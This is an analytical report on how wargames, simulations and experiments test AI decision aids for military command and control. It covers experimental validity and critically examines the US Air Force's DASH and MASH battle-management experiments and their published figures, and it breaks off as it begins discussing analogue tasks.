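# Wargames and simulated exercises as tests of AI-supported multi-domain command and control

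## Why command software is tested in games, and what makes such a test valid

Command and control (C2) is how commanders and their staffs understand a situation, decide what to do, and direct forces to do it. Armed forces are testing AI tools that take over parts of this work, such as sorting incoming reports, matching weapons to targets and drafting plans. Much of the testing happens in wargames and simulations that use invented data in place of secret data. Whether a tool that helps a staff in such a game would also help it in a war depends on the tool and, more than it may seem, on the design of the game.

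### From the incoming report to the chosen plan

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reports in *Defense Command and Control* (2025) that American operations centres rely largely on "swivel chair" analysis. Analysts collect data from several systems on several screens and type it by hand into another system, partly because the sources differ in format or level of secrecy. Choosing targets and a response to each is one C2 activity. Battle management is a narrower part of C2 that involves running activities in the field on a commander's direction. A battle manager is the operator who assigns forces to tasks during an operation.

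Multi-domain C2 coordinates forces in air, land, sea, space and cyberspace. The Pentagon's effort to achieve it, begun in 2019, is called Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, or CJADC2. CJADC2 is a concept for guiding many separate purchases, not a single system, and the Pentagon requested more than $1.4 billion for it in its 2025 budget. Its early slogan was about connecting every sensor to every shooter, but a senior Air Force official told GAO that people now largely regard that idea as unrealistic. A requirements document from October 2024 instead lists twelve functions, including tracking targets across domains and generating courses of action (COAs), which are worked-out options for dealing with a military problem. The effort continues, and The Watch's *Joint force, allies make progress on command and control modernization* (2026) describes it as a cornerstone of American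 plans for working with allies.

Suppose a patrol aircraft reports a fast vessel heading for a supply convoy. One officer compares the report with a radar track and a satellite image, each on a separate screen, to work out whether all three show the same ship. Another looks up who could act: a fighter with forty minutes of fuel, a missile battery on the coast, or a team that can jam the vessel's radar. Someone checks the rules of engagement. The staff then drafts two or three courses of action, and the commander picks one. If the staff uses an AI decision aid, the software merges the reports into one track, lists every unit that could reach the vessel in time, and drafts perhaps a dozen courses of action with the drawbacks of each, such as the stretch of sky the fighter would leave uncovered. The battle manager then rejects, edits or approves each one.

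US Air Force sources give a similar account. *Human machine teaming in battle management*, from Wright-Patterson Air Force Base, describes machines exploring many courses of action and people carrying out only some of them, which keeps options open as the situation changes. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, quoted by Joint Base San Antonio, complained that existing command and control systems leave complex decisions entirely to the human. But the software changes the outcome only through the people who use it. A staff may ignore good suggestions or accept bad ones, so testing the software alone would miss much of what affects the outcome.

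### Why the real thing is hard to test on

Large wars are rare, and nobody can refight a battle without the software to see what difference it made. Peacetime networks would be the next best place to test it, but secrecy makes that difficult. GAO explains that officials classify C2 data because it often gives the current positions of a country's own forces and the enemy's, and also to protect the sources and methods behind it. They may restrict the data at each level of classification to particular networks. Engineers without a clearance cannot look at the data their product will have to handle.

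New software also needs an Authorization to Operate before it may run on a military network. Carroll (2026), in *Outpaced*, looked for baseline figures on how long this takes and found none. One cybersecurity firm's internal survey of 20 projects recorded timelines of up to 36 months. A programme of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, ran into a backlog of more than a year. Each authorisation covers the software for a particular use, so the same product needs a separate one for a different mission, and a system that takes in raw intelligence will often need another from the intelligence agencies. In April 2025 Katie Arrington, the Pentagon's acting chief information officer, announced a faster replacement for the process, which "currently takes months or years", according to *Acting Pentagon CIO Signing Off on New, Faster Cyber Rules for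 Contractors* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. More than a year later, Carroll still considered the process a major obstacle.

An unclassified site with unclassified data avoids most of this. Companies can bring their engineers, watch operators struggle with the product, and rewrite it the same week. This is the attraction of DASH, a series of AI experiments that the US Air Force began in 2025. In Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration in latest DASH*, officers describe a plan to move whatever works there onto classified networks afterwards.

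Some tests do run on operational networks with live data, including the Pentagon's Global Information Dominance Experiments, which take place about every three months. US Central Command told GAO that tools from one of these events had increased tenfold the number of targets it could identify and act on within 24 hours. Using a real network makes a test realistic but doesn't establish what caused an improvement, and GAO reports no comparison that would separate the effect of the new tools from that of extra sensors, extra staff or a greater number of targets to find.

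### Games, exercises, simulations and experiments

People use "wargame" for almost any representation of war. Perla, Lopez and colleagues (2005), in *Gaming the GIG*, prefer a stricter definition. They mean a model of warfare, without actual forces in operation, in which opposing players' decisions shape events, which in turn shape the players' next decisions. NATO likewise looks for players who make decisions, friction from the game's mechanics, and feedback. An exercise puts real forces or a real headquarters to work in a partly simulated environment, such as an imaginary war on a real sea. A constructive simulation is a computer battle that runs without human intervention once started.

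Perla and colleagues value wargames mainly for showing why people decide as they do. They warn that a single game is one draw from a complicated random process, so its numbers, and especially its final outcome, carry limited information. Exercises produce more reliable figures on what people and equipment can do, but safety rules restrict what participants may try. Their example is the "hard deck", the altitude limit on manoeuvring in the Top Gun air-combat exercises.

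Any of these events can be an experiment, since the word describes an event's purpose. *A Framework for Understanding Experiments* (Kass, 2008) uses the standard textbook's definition, which is "to explore the effects of manipulating a variable." Richard Kass, a psychologist, had by then spent 25 years on field tests and military experiments for the US Army and the joint command that ran experiments across the services. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Experimentation for Force Development Handbook* (2021) defines experiments more widely, to include any controlled and directed activity for discovering new information about an idea, testing a hypothesis or validating a choice. On the British definition, a week in which a staff tries out an AI tool and notes down what it liked can count as an experiment. Such a week may be well worth having, but it cannot show that the tool caused anything.

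*Code of Best Practice Experimentation* (2002), published by CCRP, the Pentagon's research programme on command and control, distinguishes experiments meant for discovery, hypothesis testing and demonstration. A demonstration shows an audience something its organisers already believe works. People can easily mistake it for a test, particularly when the organisers call it an experiment.

Kass breaks an experiment into five parts. For an AI decision aid, the treatment, or presumed cause, is the tool. The experimental unit is the staff that uses it. The effect is a change in some measure of their work, such as the minutes from report to plan. A trial is one run through the scenario with all its conditions, and the analysis compares trials with the tool to baseline trials without it. An event without a baseline trial has no results to compare with the tool's.

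### Old sensors on Monday, new sensors on Tuesday

Kass's own illustration has nothing to do with AI. Planners believe that a force needs new sensors to detect time-critical targets, those it must strike quickly or lose. They hold a two-day exercise, with the current sensors on day one and the new ones on day two, and compare the percentage of targets detected. Say the figure rises from 50 to 65 per cent. Before anybody credits the new sensors, Kass wants four things, in this order:

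1. the players are able to use the new capability;
2. the analysts are able to detect a change;
3. the analysts are able to isolate the reason for the change;
4. the analysts are able to relate the result to actual operations.

Players may be unable to use a new capability for mundane reasons. The hardware breaks, the operators have had too little training, or nobody has yet worked out where the sensors should go. Results on day two are then the same as on day one or worse, and the planners have learned only that the sensors were not ready. Kass calls it almost a truism that the principal lesson of most military experiments is that the new capability was not ready. Kass's later briefing, *Framework For Understanding Experiment Design Validity* (2009), adds two less obvious failures. The scenario may never give the players an occasion to use the capability, or the measure may be too insensitive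 to detect its use. Bradford and Gellert, two retired colonels at the US Army War College, saw a similar problem in the Army's future-war games of 2021 and 2022, where players struggled as much with the mechanics of a newly built game as with the new ideas it was meant to examine.

Even if the sensors work, detections vary for reasons unrelated to them, such as haze, the time of day, a mixture of easy and hard targets, or observers who keep their logs differently. If each day offers twenty targets, the rise from 50 to 65 per cent is three targets, which a passing shower could explain. Kass treats this as a problem of signal and noise, and recommends calibrating the instruments, presenting only one or two kinds of target, holding outside conditions steady and collecting more observations. Noise mostly hides real improvements, but it can also produce false ones, especially when analysts compute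 many statistics and one changes by chance.

Even a clear rise in the number of targets found on day two might not be due to the new sensors. By then the operators have had a day's practice at finding the same sort of target, and Kass points out that they might well have found more on the second day with the old equipment. Because practice and equipment changed together, later analysis cannot separate their effects. Statisticians call such a result confounded. The planners could instead give the old sensors to one team and the new ones to another, but then any difference in skill or motivation between the teams would be confounded with the difference in equipment. The two-day exercise uses none of the standard remedies, such as counterbalancing the order of conditions.

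Finally, even if the sensors did cause the rise, they did so for particular operators, targets and terrain, and the gain may not carry over to combat. The targets may have driven down a familiar road without trying to hide. The operators may have been what Kass's briefing calls a "golden crew", with far more training than an ordinary unit gets, or the sensor may have been a stand-in that worked better than the production model will. To guard against such problems, Kass asks for operational units, realistic scenarios and a threat that reacts.

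How a test misleads depends on which requirement it fails. Unready equipment and noisy data usually make a good tool look useless, whereas a confounded comparison makes improvement from practice look like an effect of the tool. When the result does not relate to operations, the finding may be correct for the exercise but wrong for war. A finding that the staff saw no benefit from the AI therefore means little until someone has established that they could operate it. If the staff did twice as well on a second run, someone still has to check what else had changed. The briefing lists 21 threats to a sound experiment. Seven of them, the largest share, concern isolating the cause of a result.

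### Four places to hold an experiment

Kass compares four kinds of venue. In an analytic wargame, command and staff officers plan and carry out an operation. At set points, the Blue side gives its course of action to a neutral White Cell, and the Red side plans a countermove. The White Cell then adjudicates, deciding what each move achieves, often with the help of a simulation. A constructive simulation has no players. In a human-in-the-loop experiment, a real staff receives simulated sensor reports and makes real-time decisions for simulated forces. A field experiment uses real units and working prototypes in the actual environment.

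| Venue | Use the capability | Detect a change | Isolate its cause | Relate it to operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytic wargame | Easier: designers can simulate a capability that does not exist yet | Good when the strategies differ greatly | Weak: two campaigns differ in countless ways | Fair, if real units play realistic scenarios |
| Constructive simulation | Easier: designers simulate the capability | Very good: the same battle runs many times | Very good: analysts vary one parameter at a time | Doubtful: the model rests on many assumptions |
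| Human-in-the-loop experiment | Easier: designers can simulate the capability | Harder than in a constructive simulation: people vary | Middling: the battle repeats, the people change | Better than a constructive simulation, though people play differently against a computer |
| Field experiment | Hardest: the prototype must work and operators must know it | Weak: organisers seldom run several trials | Weak: the conditions are as messy as real operations | Best of the four |

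The entries follow Kass's written comparison, except the one on isolating the cause in human-in-the-loop experiments, which is an inference from his description of them as a blend of constructive simulation and field experiment.

An AI decision aid fits this scheme a little awkwardly. Kass considers the ability to examine equipment nobody has built a major strength of the simulated venues. That strength still mattered for AI when Bradford and Gellert wrote about the Army's games, because there were few true AI capabilities to test, though they cautioned that imagining a war with AI in it is different from finding out where AI helps. Working tools now exist, so experimenters can test the tool itself. They also want to know how the staff reacts to it, which a constructive simulation can't show because it has no staff. The human-in-the-loop experiment is therefore the natural choice, and DASH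 belongs in that row of the table. It is a compromise that combines real people with a repeatable battle but leaves some doubt in every column.

Field trials may only partly resolve the doubt. Grossman (1995), writing for the research organisation RAND about experiments at the US Army's National Training Center, thought they could give important qualitative insight into a proposed change, but found that the statistical problems of a single experimental rotation would limit the usefulness of the numbers.

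### Why one experiment is not enough

Kass concludes that no experiment can be fully valid. Control helps analysts detect a change and isolate its cause, but it does so by removing the free play and uncertainty that make a scenario resemble war. Repeating a trial gives more reliable results but also makes the players more familiar with the scenario. Kass also writes that satisfying any one of the four requirements for a valid experiment works against the other three. That seems too strong, since by his own account constructive simulations are ideal for both detecting a change and isolating its cause, and a well-trained crew both uses a tool properly and adds less noise. The conflict between control and realism is harder to avoid. Kass advises putting control first when experimenters expect a small effect and need to measure it precisely, and realism first when they expect a large effect and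 want to know whether ordinary units would see it in the field.

His answer is a campaign of experiments that make up for one another's weaknesses. Early simulations screen many ideas. Experimenters tolerate false positives at this stage because a later, more realistic test can still reject a bad idea, while a good idea discarded early is probably lost. Better-defined capabilities then go through many runs under many conditions to establish how large the gain is and what produces it. Next, real operators try prototypes, and they tend to find uses the designers had not thought of. The last experiments often take place inside joint exercises, where it matters more whether the participants can make the capability work than exactly what causes the result. The UK Ministry of Defence also holds that no single technique can answer every question and that experimenters generally have to combine several.

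One method, which Kass calls model-exercise-model, uses simulations before and after a single large exercise that is too expensive to repeat. Beforehand, analysts simulate many versions of the Blue force against different Red forces, pick the scenario in which the new capability helps most, and note the critical moments to watch. Independent commanders on both sides then play that scenario in the exercise. Afterwards, the analysts adjust the simulation until it matches the exercise, then rerun the alternatives, including decisions the commanders might have taken but did not. Kass defends choosing a favourable scenario by arguing that a capability that fails where it has its best chance will most likely fail elsewhere.

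Success under the most favourable conditions does not show whether the software would work under unfavourable ones. A simulation tuned to one exercise also reproduces any effect that chance had on that exercise's results, which is the weakness Perla and colleagues see in one-off games.

Campaigns also tend to narrow as resources run short. Bowden and Williams (2013), in *A Framework for Determining the Validation of Analytical Campaigns in Defence Experimentation*, describe two from the Australian Army. The first, in 2003, compared ten combinations of mortars and artillery through seminar wargames, simulation and mathematical models. Its results altered several procurement projects, but the whole analysis rested on a single brigade plan in one set of terrain. The second examined a concept for forcing an enemy to reveal himself and then destroying him with long-range fire. The wargame covered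 three types of terrain, but for lack of resources only the most dangerous went forward to the later stages. Bowden and Williams acknowledge both gaps. They also work in a different order from Kass, starting with realistic discussion and gaming to find out which variables matter, then simplifying the problem until they can solve it, and finally taking the solution back to military experts.

For a series of events to work as a campaign, somebody also has to carry the findings from one event to the next. GAO found that the organisations running the Pentagon's C2 experiments had often gathered lessons but not shared them widely, and that the experiments had no common vocabulary or guidance.

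### Internal, external and construct validity

Kass co-wrote the *Guide for Understanding and Implementing Defense Experimentation* (GUIDEx), which became the standard for judging defence experiments, according to Bowden and Williams. The Technical Cooperation Program, a research partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, published it in 2006. Much of the guide relies on two terms from the social sciences. Internal validity is the degree to which analysts can attribute an observed change to the tool under test. External validity is the degree to which a result holds for other people, tasks and settings.

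In Kass's briefing, internal validity covers using the capability, detecting a change and isolating its cause, while external validity covers relating the result to operations. Bowden and Williams use "internal validity" only for isolating the cause, and treat using the capability and detecting a change as matters of good design. The difference matters little, but the narrower usage fits the definition better, because an experiment can have a faultless comparison and still teach nothing if the software crashes.

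Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the quality it is meant to represent. It is not listed separately among the four requirements, but parts of it appear in the list of 21 threats, as measures that are insensitive to the capability and measures that do not reflect the important effects. Bowden and Williams call construct validity key to a campaign but set it aside because they assume a competent team will ensure it.

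That is reasonable for the sensors, since most people would agree on what counts as a detected target, but "a better decision" is much harder to count. A staff with an AI aid may produce more courses of action in less time, but counting and timing them doesn't show whether any are good. In a briefing, Kass warns against approximate measures, such as measuring time instead of whether something happens "in time". If a strike must start within ten minutes to catch its target, a tool that cuts the staff's work from eleven minutes to nine catches a target that would have escaped, while one that cuts it from eight minutes to two saves more time but catches no more targets.

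## The US Air Force's DASH experiments: design and reported results

The US Air Force ran five events in the DASH series in Las Vegas between April 2025 and July 2026, one of them under the name MASH. Each time, programmers had about two weeks to build AI tools for one or more battle-management decisions, and military operators tried the tools in a simulated battle. In the third event, the Air Force judged 97 per cent of the best tool's courses of action viable, meaning workable and tactically sound, compared with 48 per cent of those that people wrote.

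### The Transformational Model

The Air Force chooses what to test from its Transformational Model for Decision Advantage, which Colonel Jonathan Zall developed in 2022. The model is a catalogue of the decisions that make up command and control, with the information each one requires, although Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* describes it as an AI. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*, it has 52 of these "subfunctions", with 13 in battle management and the rest in battle command, battle planning and battle analysis.

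Zall told DefenseScoop that watching today's staffs would show how they work now, which may not be how they ought to work. He wanted to give the people who buy military systems a better goal. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Request for Information (RFI) for Transformational Model* (2025), the notice that invited companies to the first event, derives the thirteen subfunctions from five assumptions about the battlefield. These are that no two things on it are in identical states at once, forces are unevenly spread, the situation changes, information is incomplete and uncertain, and missions are difficult and resources short. The laboratory concludes from these assumptions that the subfunctions cover every battle-management decision without overlapping, whatever the period, geography, organisation or doctrine. Nearly any war would satisfy the five assumptions, so it isn't obvious why exactly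 thirteen subfunctions follow from them.

The first three DASH events tested three successive subfunctions, one per event. The earlier example of a fast vessel heading for a supply convoy illustrates the sequence.

The "Perceive actionable entity" function determines what the force could do about the vessel, whether that is possible, desirable and permitted, and how long the opportunity will last. It also flags conflicts between the effects the force wants. The output is a "BattleEffect", a change of state with its limits and time window, such as stopping the vessel within the next 25 minutes without firing into neutral waters. The entity can be a target, but it can also be a ship to refuel or a pilot to rescue.

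"Match effectors" finds and ranks the units, platforms or weapons that might achieve the effect. For the vessel, it might rank the fighter first and the coastal missile battery second. The request for proposals for the second event, posted on the procurement site BidNet Direct, calls for a "partially ordered" set of matches. This means the software may leave two options unranked relative to each other if there is no good reason to prefer either.

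The "generate battle courses of action" function turns a match into a plan by adding everything else needed to carry it out. The fighter may need a tanker, an aircraft to keep the vessel in view, a data link and a route that avoids enemy radar. Each function uses the output of the one before, so a mistake about what the rules of engagement allow could spoil the plan two steps later.

The Air Force eventually hopes to have a small, replaceable program, or microservice, for each subfunction. "We're not professional scientists," Zall told DefenseScoop about the experiments, "but we're trying to exercise the scientific method".

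### Two weeks on an unclassified site

The Advanced Battle Management System Cross-Functional Team, which sets requirements for the Air Force's contribution to CJADC2, leads the series. The 805th Combat Training Squadron, a battle laboratory also known as the Shadow Operations Center-Nellis, writes the scenarios and runs the simulation. The Air Force Research Laboratory helps run the events, and its 711th Human Performance Wing studies the operators.

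The DASH experiments had a rehearsal in September 2024. Henley's *Optimizing decision advantage through human-machine team experimentation* describes eight company teams and one military team writing software to generate courses of action. The teams had three days to refine the software before operators spent two days examining it. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who then led the cross-functional team, said the results "certainly exceeded human ability", but that his team needed more detailed data before making a final judgement.

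DASH doubled the time. The Air Force Research Laboratory's notice set out this schedule for the first event:

- on 31 March 2025, lessons on the model and an initial run of the scenario;
- from 1 to 4 April, software development;
- on 7 April, an optional run to check progress, with development continuing until 8 April;
- from 8 to 10 April, final runs with the software.

Developers first watched a crew make the decisions without their help. They then wrote code with operators available to explain the work and criticise the results. Each company could send at most four people. Companies kept their intellectual property, but the government reserved the right to analyse all the data.

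The notice listed four questions about the people and software working together, or the "human-machine team": how many chances to make a decision the team recognises and misses, how fast it decides, how accurate its decisions are, and how confident the operator is in the answer. A further question concerned technical requirements for future software. The laboratory planned to assess the tools on decision speed, correctness, completeness and user experience. Cannon had explained completeness at the 2024 rehearsal as whether the machine considered every available asset, so that it did not miss a good option.

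Holding the experiments at an unclassified site avoids the clearances and slow software approvals that classified networks require. It also makes it easier for allies to join. Canadian operators took part in DASH 1, and Canadian and British operators took part in DASH 3. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the 805th during these events, said the low security barrier was intentional.

In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, Finney also argued that companies usually arrive with a product they think the Air Force wants. He would like to use the events to find out what it needs, write that down as requirements, and buy software that meets them. On this view, the Air Force can discard the code from any one sprint as long as it keeps the requirements.

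### DASH 1: what to do about an entity

In April 2025, four company teams and one from the Shadow Operations Center built tools for "perceive actionable entity". Henley (2025) reports in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* that American and Canadian battle managers worked through a combat scenario with their existing tools and training, and then "similar but not identical" scenarios with the new software.

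Cannon reported, from an initial analysis, that the human-machine team's average decision time had fallen seven-fold. He said the software responded to more than twice as many dilemmas as people alone and produced three times as many valid BattleEffects. He described its errors, after a week's worth of coding, as "on par with human error".

Only the seven-fold figure describes people using the software. The other results compare the software's output with that of people working without it, and an operator would still have to read the extra output. If "on par" means the software and the people had the same error rate, the software would have produced three times as many faulty answers as well as three times as many valid ones.

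The operators found that the tools helped them process information and took little training to use, though Henley calls the evidence for this favourable reaction anecdotal.

### DASH 2: choosing the weapon

At the July 2025 event, part of which DefenseScoop watched, six company teams and one military team worked on "match effectors". Lieutenant Colonel Wesley Schultz, then director of operations at the Shadow Operations Center, described the scenario as a generic fight between red and blue in which blue aircraft cross to the red side, attack and leave. Besides aircraft, the available weapons included Army missile-defence batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber capabilities.

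Companies tested their code in 45-minute simulations called "vulnerabilities". When a tasking order arrived, the software read it and produced a ranked list of available effectors, often with reasons for the ranking. Developers sat beside the battle managers during the runs, and some went through the simulation while airmen instructed them. Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, said this taught the vendors to "speak the language", so the tools came to fit how the operators worked.

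Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger said he would instinctively send a reconnaissance aircraft to investigate something, even though a satellite might be able to investigate it without putting a crew at risk. He also said he lacked the training to make full use of the other services' systems.

Colonel John Ohlund, who had succeeded Cannon, told DefenseScoop that the machines made recommendations sixteen times faster than humans and produced thirty times as many solutions. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reported that the machines made recommendations in under ten seconds. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the cross-functional team, gave figures that imply a much larger speed ratio in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025).

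| Reported figure | Who gave it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 16 times faster | Ohlund | Speed of the machines' recommendations; he did not give the two times behind the ratio |
| Under 10 seconds | U.S. Department of War | Time for the machines to produce recommendations |
| 30 times more | Ohlund and the U.S. Department of War | Number of options, against human-only teams |
| More than 6,000 | Ohlund and the U.S. Department of War | Solutions from each of two vendors, for about 20 problems in an hour |
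| 10 in about 8 seconds, against 3 in about 16 minutes | Claude | Courses of action from the AI tools and from human staff |
| 400 times faster | Breaking Defense | Courses of action per unit of time, calculated from Claude's figures |

The 400-fold rate combines speed and quantity. Sixteen minutes is 960 seconds, 120 times as long as the machines took, and the machines' batch was about 3.3 times as large. Multiplying the two gives 400. Ohlund's sixteen-fold and thirty-fold figures measure speed and quantity separately.

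That explains only part of the disagreement. Claude's figures give a speed ratio of 120, not 16. Senior Airman Besner Carranza, a battle manager, remembered the whole process taking about ten minutes in the baseline run. Compared with ten seconds, that would make the ratio 60. The quantities don't match either. At Claude's pace, a human team would write about 11 courses of action in an hour, and thirty times that is fewer than 350, far short of 6,000. The thirty-fold figure may be an average over all the tools, or it may leave out near-duplicates, but the Air Force has not explained it.

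None of these figures shows how long a battle manager took to reach a decision with the tool. The Department of War wrote that the final demonstrations compared human-only with human-machine performance in speed, quantity and quality, so decision times were presumably recorded.

Accounts of the recommendations' quality were less enthusiastic. Ohlund said the software's error rate was the same as the humans'. About 70 per cent of one vendor's recommendations were valid, he said, and he estimated that a single fix to the algorithm would have raised that share to more than 90 per cent. Claude said that the machines' courses of action "weren't necessarily completely viable", and gave an example in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The software might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without taking account of cloud. An operator could easily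 miss a mistake like that in a long list of plausible options. Claude blamed the two-week limit, which left no time to build in checks.

Some of the problems came from the data. Mohan said the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message, which DefenseScoop took as a sign that the Air Force could organise its data better. One company team wanted the Air Force to release sample data when it asked for proposals, so that developers could prepare.

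### DASH 3: the 97 per cent

DASH 3, in September 2025, focused on generating whole courses of action. Six companies and a military team again built the tools. According to Ohlund in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'*, the Air Force picked the companies whose proposals showed the best understanding of the problem, and rotated American, Canadian and British operators of junior and senior rank through the runs. Some of the problems were routine for the Air Force, such as planning an airstrike or diverting aircraft from a damaged base. Others were more obscure, such as investigating an odd electromagnetic signal or protecting a disabled Navy vessel adrift.

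Wright-Patterson Air Force Base published the results in January 2026. The tools produced multi-domain courses of action in under a minute, taking account of risk, fuel, timing, routes and the mix of forces, while people typically took about 19 minutes. Ohlund described the machines as "up to 90% faster", which may understate the difference, since a cut from 19 minutes to one is about 95 per cent. He put the viability of the best tool's solutions at 97 per cent, compared with 48 per cent for the human ones.

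The 97 per cent figure therefore applies to only one of several tools, and it describes the machine's own proposals, not the plans of a crew that used it. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who arrived sceptical and left more trusting, called some of the AI's outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point for people to build on. Her remark is consistent with the official figure, because a viable plan can still need work and she may have used a different tool.

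Ohlund said his team had observed no hallucinations. The organisers helped prevent them by giving the tools a fixed set of documents and performance figures to draw on. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* points out that restricting a model to verified data is a well-known way to reduce hallucinations.

The simulation mostly left out weather, which had caused problems for some of the tools in DASH 2. Staff added it by hand through "white carding", for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed or a flight would be late. Finney told SIGNAL Media that it was important to include weather in the event. Ohlund said it had not been a primary focus.

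In an interview with Breaking Defense soon after the results came out, Ohlund listed caveats that change how to interpret the 97 and 48 per cent figures.

He said the organisers had deliberately given the operators multi-domain problems outside their normal training, with an hour to solve them. Most participants knew air operations. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The organisers also wanted everyone under stress, with constant demands for immediate decisions. So the 48 per cent figure comes from people doing unfamiliar work under pressure and does not measure how well Air Force staffs plan the operations they train for.

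The operators were also unfamiliar with the systems and data. They normally work on classified networks with real performance figures, but here they used unclassified approximations of both.

People and machines received the same briefing, which Ohlund put at "probably about 20 pages". It covered everything from the commander's intent to spreadsheets of missiles and jammers with their chances of defeating each target. Under pressure, the operators often forgot or misremembered parts of it, but, as Ohlund said, "the computer does not forget." The two sides also prepared differently. The company whose algorithm scored 97 per cent had put all the data into a consistent form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into something the algorithm could use. The people who did that work deserve some of the credit for the score, and in a real operation the staff would need someone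 to repeat it whenever the data changed.

Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for planning staffs to use in operations, although Finney had said after DASH 1 that putting developers among operators would make their tools "operational from day one". Ohlund sounded more like Finney when he summed up the year. He told Osborn (2026), in *Air Force AI shortens targeting attack from 10 minutes to 10 seconds*, that the 2025 events were meant to find out whether AI was ready, whether industry had usable tools or how much more development they needed, and how good the AI was. He said all the hypotheses had turned out to be true to varying degrees, but he had listed questions rather than hypotheses, and he did not say what result would have counted as a failure.

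### MASH and the DASH of July 2026

Each event before 2026 tested a single function. The Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (MASH) combined the three functions. The official call (HigherGov, *Call 01 MASH*) scheduled it for 4 to 15 May 2026.

Six companies and the Shadow Operations Center's programmers took part. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, each simulation used three microservices from different teams, one for each function. The Air Force Research Laboratory had built a program called the orchestrator to pass data between them. The operators saw the same interface whichever company's software was running, so a better display could not sway their opinion of a tool. Space Force members, known as Guardians, worked in the crews for the first time, and four allied nations sent observers.

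According to *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026), operators also tested the software's reasoning and reported its faults to developers who sat directly behind them. Elizabeth Frost, who led MASH for the laboratory, saw a "remarkable increase" in the volume and quality of courses of action in the second week.

The only figures came from one participant, Captain Adam Sochia, who said that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for a single tasking, and that with the tool it could do five or six. This compares the same crew with and without the software, but the crew had also had a week's practice by then, which may account for part of the improvement. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that data analysis was "ongoing" and that the initial trends resembled the earlier successes.

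The next DASH ran in July 2026 and covered a fourth function, "posture and sustain assets". The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Call 02 DASH* (2026) asked for software that could find gaps, weigh trade-offs and assess an opponent's possible counter-moves. It offered each company up to $36,000 from a budget of about $216,000, enough for six full awards. Companies had to bring their own computers. The laboratory wanted to see whether the software was useful and fitted the model, not to buy a finished product.

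A Guardian led the crew this time. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that the scenario included awkward geography and logistics, and rules of engagement that changed during play. New laboratory software assessed the baseline runs and the runs with company tools in real time, and showed vendors and operators the measurements from each trial. Frost said the data confirmed that battle managers face the same basic mental demands in every domain. Ohlund said the experiment had focused on game theory and that the series was moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Henley's account, published in September, contains no performance figures.

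Finney had told SIGNAL Media to expect three events in 2026. By early December there was no public account of a third.

### What the Air Force has not published

The public has only headline figures from the experiments, and these come from press releases, interviews and a few reporters' visits. The Air Force Research Laboratory appears to have published no data paper on any of the events, though it promised in its notice for DASH 1 to share the results with "government stakeholders".

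The most basic gap is that no official has said how many operators took part in each comparison, how many runs they made or how many plans they wrote. The 48 per cent in DASH 3 could be 12 plans out of 25 or 120 out of 250, and the smaller sample would be much weaker evidence. If one plan took 19 minutes, a crew would finish about three in an hour, so a large sample would have needed many runs. The Air Force also has not given the spread around any of its averages.

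The Air Force has also not said who graded the plans or by what standard. It has not published the DASH 3 scores of the tools that ranked below the winner, or the viability of the plans that crews made with a tool's help. The companies remain anonymous. It has published no figures for how many chances to decide the team misses or how confident the operator is in the answer, which were two of the original questions from 2025.

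Much of this information probably exists. The 711th Human Performance Wing collected data on performance, workload and teamwork during DASH 2, and the laboratory's software measured every trial in July 2026. The contract documents for that event also require Air Force Research Laboratory contractors to submit technical reports on their methods and results.

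## Building an unclassified task that stands in for the real one

The DASH organisers kept the military setting of their problems but replaced the secret weapons data with unclassified approximations. Other experimenters change the setting too, and have a team fight a forest fire or search for people lost at sea. Both approaches give the team an analogue task, which is an unclassified task that makes the same mental demands as a real one. Such a task can test an AI tool only on the demands that the designers kept.

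### From the operations room to the game

Designers start by studying people who do the real job. They list the decisions those people make, the information each decision needs, and how late or wrong that information tends to be. The Air Force's Transformational Model is a list of this kind, although it was not based on watching staffs at work. The designers then pick the demands that are relevant to their question, invent data that create those demands, and ask practitioners to play through the task and criticise it.

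When the fast vessel headed for the supply convoy, the officers had to decide whether three reports described one ship, find a unit that could reach it in time, check what the rules allowed, and choose a plan. A designer could keep all four steps in a coastguard game about a drifting tanker. The reports would come from a ship's radio, a harbour radar and a fisherman, and would disagree by an amount the designer sets. A rescue helicopter with forty minutes of fuel would replace the fighter, and a ban on flying over the port would replace the rules of engagement. Students could play it, and no one would need a security clearance. Unlike the real task, though, the game would have no opponent trying to deceive the players and no decision about whether to kill a crew.

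The US Army Research Institute followed roughly this route when it studied soldiers who collaborate over a network. Its psychologists first observed and interviewed soldiers who operated digital systems. Many needed to know how their own system fitted in with the others, and in one command centre soldiers had put two systems side by side and were training each other. In *Performance in Non-Face-to-Face Collaborative Information Environments*, Schaab, Dressel and colleagues (2007) used this observation to design an experiment on whether teams do better when members learn each other's jobs. They took an existing game about finding missile launchers and studied what players must notice, remember and decide, a method called cognitive task analysis. They found that players gain from working together when they decide where to send their sensors and when they judge how far to trust the reports.

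A practitioner's approval is fairly weak evidence that a game stands in well for the real task, since a game can look familiar and still reward the wrong habits. It is stronger evidence if people who are good at the real job also do well at the game.

### Between chess and a full wargame

Researchers have several names for these tasks, and the meanings overlap.

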